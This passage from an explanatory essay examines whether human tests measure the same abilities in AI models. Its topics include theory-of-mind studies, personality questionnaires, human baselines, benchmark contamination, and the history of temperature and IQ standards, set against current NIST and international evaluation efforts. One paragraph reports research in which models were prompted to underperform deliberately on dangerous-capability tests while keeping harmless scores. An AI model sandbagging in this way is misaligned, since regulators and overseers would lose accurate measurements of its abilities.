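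Ullman also argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 simple products right but cannot multiply 213 by 261, nobody should conclude that it is over 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. The analogy is persuasive here because the failures followed a pattern, but it would be less persuasive if they were scattered, since people make scattered mistakes too. A full comparison would also give the altered stories to people, some of whom would skim past the word "transparent".

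Later models did better. For a study published in 2024, Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Other researchers found that GPT-4 matched people on tests of false belief and did better than them on tests of irony and other indirect language.

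*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that models that reason before answering handle altered stories and prompts better. The researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the originals might by then have been in the training data. They tested models including GPT-5 and Claude, and compared Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. They attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more dependably, and doubt that the models had gained a new way of thinking about minds.

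Even on that cautious reading, a pass now means more than it did in 2023. A psychologist can expect a child who passes the original test to understand that Sam can see through a transparent bag. The same expectation was wrong for GPT-3.5 but is more often right for reasoning models. Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person can therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

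### Questionnaires lose their structure

The most direct tests of invariance have used personality questionnaires. Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which they found through factor analysis. A statement such as "I am someone who is inventive" should load strongly on open-mindedness and weakly on the other four traits.

One statement in a personality questionnaire had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, close to its loading of 0.24 on neuroticism. The squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that a trait accounts for, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in people and about 6% in GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave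 the same response to each of them every time.

One weakness of this comparison is that the human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while the other comes from chance variation in one model. One person who answered the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that other ways of producing variation, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, also failed to show invariance.

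*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several other studies with similar findings. In one from 2023, three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the Big Five personality traits. A common check of whether questions about the same trait get consistent answers could still give good results. A 2025 factor analysis also failed to recover the five traits.

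A model's average score can look human even when its answers contradict each other. Suppose it rates both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" 4 out of 5. The scorer reverses the second answer to 2, so the average for extraversion is 3. In one large sample, human averages on the five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's score would look ordinary.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the questions. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) tested models in eight languages and found that scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% in 43 of 112 categories. People's answers also vary across languages, but they usually come from different people with different cultures, whereas here the same model answered in each language.

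Whether the scores predict behaviour matters more to most users. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with what the models did in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative. A company that used such a test to choose the least sexist model could end up with one of the most sexist.

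This evidence applies less directly to tests of ability. A model can describe itself on a questionnaire in ways that have little to do with how it acts, but a model that keeps solving new mathematics problems correctly can do at least that kind of mathematics. However, the structure of abilities may also differ between models and people, since Ilić and Gignac did not find the narrower abilities they expected in language models.

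### What the reviews found

Researchers can check whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines only if both have answered the same questions under known conditions. Two reviews from 2025 show that this rarely happens.

In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Kevin Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, summarise the main problems as small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

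The second of those problems rules out a proper test of invariance. Suppose people answer 100 questions from a benchmark and a model answers all 5,000. The two averages can still be roughly comparable, as long as the 100 were chosen at random. But for the other 4,900 questions, nobody can check whether the ones that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

Bean and colleagues looked at the benchmarks themselves. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and expert reviewers chose the final 445. Most had no human baseline. Of all the benchmarks in the review:

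- 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources
- 12.3% used only material that was readily available
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks for something similar

Reusing an exam takes little work, but examiners write for people and leave out checks that people don't need. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam is unlikely to ask the same question in several wordings, since a pupil who understands one will usually understand the others. Models can give different answers when the wording changes.

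The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may be better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how those people were recruited, and how their test conditions differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why.

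### Questions that are hard for both

The best reason to think that human tests measure at least partly the same thing in models is that people and models often struggle with the same questions. Romero and colleagues consider the evidence for this sufficient, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty. In METR's results, for example, models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer.

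In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues gave several families of language models tasks whose difficulty they could control, such as addition and anagrams. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, and their success rate fell along roughly the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses.

The agreement did not hold for very easy questions. Even large models got some of them wrong, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking answers. Larger models trained to follow instructions were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided answering. Those models are now old, but in November 2026 DeepMind still thought unreliability on simple questions was worth a new test.

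Suppose people get 99% of easy questions right, 60% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, while a model gets 90%, 80% and 70%. The order of difficulty is the same for both. But a person who can do the hard questions will almost never miss an easy one, while the model misses one easy question in ten even though it gets most of the hard ones right.

On eight of the nine 2026 tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, models did worse as the questions became harder by the designers' standards. Vocabulary was the exception, since "investiture" was about as easy for the models as "break". The models had presumably seen even rare words many times in training, whereas a person may never have come across some of them. However, the vocabulary scores were all above 95%, so harder questions might have revealed a difference.

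Even if people and models find the same questions hard, a test may measure different things in them. Heavier loads are harder to move for both a horse and a lorry, so a load's weight helps to predict whether either will manage it, but this does not make a test of a horse's muscles informative about an engine. Similarly, how hard people find a question can help to forecast whether a model will get it right, without showing that the model has the same abilities as a person.

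### Tests that are unfair to machines

Human tests can overstate a machine's abilities, but they can also hide them. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues kept the word "Listen" in the Wechsler instructions, some models replied that they were text-based and could not hear. Scoring that reply as a memory failure would be a mistake, because it doesn't show how well the model can remember.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers should separate what a system knows from what it can show on a particular test. Psychologists already do this with children and animals. For example, a baby who cannot point to the right answer may still look at it longer. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same limits where possible, and otherwise adapting the task to each.

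For the digit test, the tester could let people keep the printed list, or remove the list from the model's input before it answers. The first change would bring many people close to a perfect score, and the second would leave many models with nothing to recall unless they could store notes. Both versions are fair in that conditions are equal, but they would give opposite impressions of who has the better memory.

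*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2025), describes two human-centred biases. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when the format or some extra demand may have caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. Few people would say that a calculator cannot multiply just because it does not use the method children learn at school.

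A grammar study by Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind illustrates the first bias. Earlier researchers had found that people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had some training on the task and the models had none. When Lampinen put a few simple examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had.

These replies are strong, but they could be used to excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always suggest another format. They should have to predict which change will help and then show that it does, without revealing the answer to the model. Lampinen's experiment and the comparison of algebra in words and in pictures both meet that standard.

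Ullman's objection also holds despite the charge of bias, because it rests on GPT-3.5's wrong answers when the story changed. Those errors would count against any method, human or not. A shortcut stops working when the surface details change, so a system that keeps solving new versions of a problem should be credited with the ability, however strange its method.

Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines matters less when the test is a sample of the work itself, as when experts check a model's translations. It matters more when someone uses a score to predict something else, such as using a bar exam result to predict the quality of legal advice.

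Sühr and colleagues would replace human tests with new ones based on qualities that distinguish AI systems from one another. Such tests could be better for choosing between models. But used alone, they could not show how a model compares with a person, which many employers and governments want to know.

### A study that could settle it

For any particular test, researchers could find out whether it carries over:

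1. Write several hundred new questions for each of a few abilities, keep them private, and put each problem in at least two formats.
2. Give the same questions to several thousand people and to many different AI models, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Fit one statistical model in which the loadings and intercepts are the same for both groups and one in which they can differ, and see whether the second fits clearly better.
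4. Check whether the scores predict performance on real work equally well in both groups.

Collecting enough human answers would be expensive but feasible. For *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), 300 medical students in China answered questions from the same 1,737-item test as the models, with six answers per question. That is enough to estimate the students' average well, but too few to show how hard each question is. If half of all students know the answer to a question, an estimate from six of them has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With 200 answers per question, the standard error would be 3.5 points, but the study would have needed 10,000 students.

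Finding enough independent models is harder. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but Sühr and colleagues note that many of them are versions of a few originals, so treating them all as independent would overstate how varied the sample is. Researchers also disagree about whether a model is more like one person or a whole population, since the same model can answer in the style of many different people.

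With only one model, researchers could find people with the same total score and compare results question by question. If the test measures the same thing in both, and 80% of those people get a certain kind of question right, the model should also get that kind right about 80% of the time. If the model solves most of the questions they find hard and misses many that they find easy, the same total means different things for the model and for the people.

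Researchers can also run experiments on machines that nobody could run on people. They can remove a model's notes or shorten its input, then see which scores change. Removing its notes should lower its score on a test of long-term memory but not its vocabulary score. If the memory score did not change, the test would be measuring something else in that model.

Probably only some questions measure the same thing in people and machines. Testers could compare the two using only those questions, much as the organisers of international school tests can drop a question that turns out to favour one country.

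## Why no proposal has become the standard

Some researchers think there is no standard because the science is immature, and that choosing one would be premature until people understand what AI tests measure. Others think existing methods are good enough for a useful first version, and that no organisation has had both the authority and the motive to produce one. More research would help if the science is the obstacle, but otherwise an organisation would have to take responsibility for setting a standard.

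### Humanity's Last Exam

A standard has to last long enough for people to adopt it, and most AI tests don't. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from very hard questions written by experts in many fields. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which probably explains part of the rise.

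Some of the remaining 26 points may also be unattainable, because some of the exam's official answers may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. If 10% of an exam's official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis.

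Many tests become outdated in less time than it takes to write a formal standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally allows 18 to 36 months for a new one. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in 18 months and about 1,000-fold in 36. A committee that began with tasks at the limit of AI's ability would publish a test that was trivial for the newest models.

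But this argument applies only to a fixed set of questions, and a scale can stay the same while the questions change. Mercury boils in a furnace, so engineers measure the temperature there with other instruments, but they still state it in degrees. Epoch's index and ADeLe both let testers add harder questions and keep the same unit.

### What human results would cost

A scale with a human reference point also needs people to take the tests. Human samples are usually small, and testers rarely publish people's answers to individual questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications critical of benchmarks, lists missing human results among the weaknesses it found.

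Testing people on short tasks costs a modest amount. ARC Prize paid participants in its human study roughly $60,000 in total, before bonuses. Testing people on professional work costs far more. Having three people each attempt 100 tasks of 40 hours each, at METR's minimum of $50 an hour, would cost $600,000.

That is a lot for a university department but very little for a government or a leading AI company. Governments already pay to test hundreds of thousands of pupils for PISA so they can compare their schools. The shortage of human data therefore looks more like an institutional problem than a scientific one, at least for tasks that take hours rather than months.

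### Which results developers publish

Benchmark scores help companies attract customers and investors, so developers have little reason to publish bad ones. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and chance decides which scores higher on each, each model will win about ten. Each developer can then publish accurate scores from only the benchmarks its own model won.

Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests either. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for replicating the results. No more than ten reported statistical significance or repeated the test. In another study they cite, the developers of only nine of 30 models reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

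Regulation can reverse the incentive to score well, because a developer that wants to avoid extra rules may prefer a low score on dangerous abilities. In 2024 researchers showed that this was technically easy by prompting GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing as well as before on harmless ones. A standard that served both customers and regulators would discourage such tricks, since lowering the score for regulators would also lower it for customers.

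Medicine had a similar problem with drug companies that published only their successful trials. Regulators in many countries now require companies to register trials in advance. An independent tester could likewise announce a list of AI tests before seeing any results, then publish every result. This would require authority over developers, but not a new theory of intelligence.

### Secret questions

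In 2023 GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, if they had appeared before 5 September 2021. It solved none of the later ones. It had probably memorised the older answers during training.

Keeping questions secret prevents this, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because most of its questions are public. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes, recommends keeping questions or answers private. It also tells evaluators to inspect the questions by hand where possible, which they cannot do when someone else keeps the questions secret.

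Canada's AI safety institute proposes a compromise in which evaluators would be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute summarises the proposal in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). PISA's organisers publish some questions after each round and keep others secret so they can reuse them to link one round's results to the next.

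A trusted organisation could also hold the questions and run the tests itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to do this. In a road map dated 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which developers volunteer models for testing on unseen data. NIST supplies the same data and scoring for everyone. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

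### Six research communities

People who test AI also want different things from a test. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six approaches. The last column of the table applies each approach to an imaginary AI system that gives medical advice.

| Approach | Papers | Main aim | Possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 (57%) | Compare systems on the same tasks | Which system answers the most exam questions correctly? |
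| Exploratory | 18 (14%) | Test hypotheses about how a system thinks | Does its diagnosis depend on the symptoms or on the patient's wording? |
| Construct-oriented | 15 (12%) | Measure underlying abilities | How well does it reason about probability? |
| Safety evaluations | 13 (10%) | Find dangerous behaviour | Can a user trick it into recommending a fatal dose? |
| Engineering assurance | 10 (8%) | Set limits on how badly a system can fail | How often does it fail in the worst conditions? |
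| Real-world impact | 4 (3%) | Measure effects on people | Do doctors who use it make fewer mistakes? |

The shares are rough estimates because Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety and counted some twice. But construct-oriented research, which comes closest to what a general scale of ability needs, is still a small part of the field.

The communities also use the same words differently. A regulator may use "capability evaluation" to mean a check on whether a system is safe to release, while a company that wants to buy the system uses the term to mean a check on whether it can do a particular job. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring abilities and for identifying risks.

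People with different aims can still share a common unit. Cooks, doctors and engineers care about different temperatures, but all measure them in degrees. The split does help explain why so few researchers work on a common unit, since most can publish in their own field without one. Some researchers are trying to connect the fields. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes AI Construct Lexis, a shared map of abilities, tests and tasks. In October, a workshop organised with the Stanford AIMS Lab invited researchers from machine learning, statistics, psychometrics, economics and policy.

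### How temperature became a standard

People measured temperature for about two centuries before they had a good theory of what it was. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers could not agree even on the fixed points of the scale. Proposals included human body heat and the melting point of butter. Boiling water seemed more reliable, but its temperature varied with the air pressure and the container. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam rather than the water.

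Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree in between. Suppose makers mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, they would already need to know the true temperature. AI indexes have the same circular problem, because nobody can check whether their points are equal steps in ability without another measure of ability.

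In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer using almost no theory. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities, which was a good reason to prefer air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then based a temperature scale on the new theory of heat. Physicists used existing thermometers to connect this scale to real measurements, then used the theory to correct the thermometers.

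Extending the scale was risky. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and used the expansion of a piece of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit's. By his conversion, cast iron melted at almost 18,000 °F, but the true figure is about 2,200 °F. Later investigators found the error using several other methods, whose results roughly agreed with one another but not with his.

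AI researchers could apply Regnault's test now by building the same index from two collections of benchmarks that share no questions, then checking whether the gaps between models are the same in both versions. Epoch's and Anthropic's indexes agreed closely on four older OpenAI models, which is encouraging, but the two indexes probably shared some tests.

Fixed points are harder to establish for AI than for temperature. Anyone can boil water to calibrate a thermometer, but Epoch's index takes its unit from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which their developers can withdraw. Models that anyone can download and keep unchanged would be better reference points, even if they were less capable.

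### How IQ became a standard

In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test to help schools identify children who needed special teaching. Lewis Terman of Stanford University adapted it for Americans in 1916. During the First World War the US Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.7 million men, and schools and colleges took up similar tests afterwards.

Psychologists disagreed about what intelligence tests measured. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers to define intelligence and received very different answers. Two years later Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence, as something measurable, was what the tests tested. The tests spread anyway, because large institutions had to sort many people quickly and a common score made that easier.

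The early adoption of intelligence tests did harm. One question in the army's tests required recruits to know that Crisco was a food, which was much easier for someone who had grown up in the United States. Immigrants' scores rose with their years in the country. Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had worked on the tests, nevertheless argued in 1923 that the results showed southern and eastern Europeans to be less intelligent. He withdrew the claim in 1930, but by then Congress had sharply restricted immigration from those regions. Historians disagree about how much the tests influenced that decision.

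Some standards in AI research arose by accident. According to Eriksson and colleagues, a photograph from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* became a standard test image in computer vision because someone happened to walk in with the magazine when researchers needed a picture. Benchmarks can also become popular because developers introduced them alongside a successful model. Of 3,765 benchmarks in one study, only a small minority came into wide use.

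People adopted measures of temperature and intelligence before they agreed on a theory of either. Thermometer makers could find errors by placing instruments in the same bath of water and comparing the readings, but the army's intelligence testers had no similar way to check what their scores meant. AI testers are closer to the army's position, and they also face the difficulty that machines and people may solve the same problem in different ways.

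### What the standards bodies have published

NIST is the obvious candidate in the United States, since it also maintains the country's physical units. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. Besides starting its testing programme, NIST issued four documents on evaluation in 2026:

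- **AI 800-2 (30 January, draft)** covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. In the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".
- **AI 800-3 (February)** offers statistical models for analysing benchmark results, and NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces it.
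- **AI 200-2 (7 August, draft)** is a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit one organisation's needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains that AI has too many uses for a less flexible approach.
- **SP 2400-801 (24 November, draft)** is about measuring uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February.

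AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its accuracy on those 100 is 80%. If those questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the estimate of its accuracy on the whole set has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Developers who report differences of one or two points often ignore this uncertainty.

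CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It has also agreed to support testing when federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST. That agreement could be the most important step for adoption, because a large buyer can make a measure standard, as the army did for intelligence tests, though secrecy would limit this influence. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not publish the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

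The international network behind the guide on automated evaluation has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when they decided to concentrate on measurement. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. For example, members agreed that evaluators should have clear objectives and include estimates of uncertainty. They had not agreed on how to test whole systems or how flexible a report template should be.

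The network's July guide is more detailed, but leaves out AI agents and the interpretation of results. It calls for the same scoring rules for every model, but lets evaluators adapt the prompts if they want to measure each model's best performance, so two evaluators could follow the guide and report different scores for the same model.

ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have published several standards for AI. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines terms, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. None of the three provides a scale for comparing AI with people.

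MLCommons, an industry consortium, has come closer to a common test, though its AILuminate benchmark measures safety rather than general ability. Released in December 2024, the benchmark grades chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent" on how often they give harmful responses in 12 categories, mostly by comparing each chatbot with a set of reference models. The official test prompts are secret.

### Science or institutions

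MLCommons also runs MLPerf, which has become a standard way to compare the speed of AI hardware. One of its main tests measures how many minutes a computer takes to train a given model to a given quality. Rival chip makers compete on it, although they have the usual incentives to publish only good results. An industry body can therefore agree on a demanding test and keep updating it when the test measures something as clearly defined as time. Intelligence is less clearly defined, which must be part of the reason it has no similar standard.

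The international network is further evidence against a purely institutional explanation. It has government backing, technical staff and regular meetings, but its members have so far standardised only how to run tests, not how to interpret the results. Politics may also play a part, since NIST (2026) says CAISI will advocate for US interests in the network's discussions. But the network has not published a scale that its members then rejected for political reasons.

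METR's time horizon counts against the view that the science must come before a standard. An organisation of about 30 people, founded in 2023, produced a measure that OpenAI and Anthropic compete on, according to The Indian Express. The measure spread without the help of a standards body, while critics were still disputing its methods. It falls short of being a standard partly for institutional reasons. METR alone chooses the tasks and revises the calculations, and it depends on free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests.

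Eriksson and colleagues argue that regulators do not necessarily need standard benchmarks, but do need standard ways of judging which benchmarks to trust. This proposal fits what NIST and the network are already doing. It would help a hospital or a bank choose a test, but would not show how a system compares with a person.

A second organisation could apply Regnault's test to the time horizon. It would write its own software tasks, recruit its own professionals and measure the same models, excluding any for which either set of tasks was too easy. If the two sets of horizons were within about 50% of each other, the method would be ready for a standards body to adopt, at least for software. If they differed fivefold, a standard based on METR's horizons would reflect the habits of the particular professionals METR hired. A gap that large is possible, because METR's contractors were much slower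 than the people who maintained its software.
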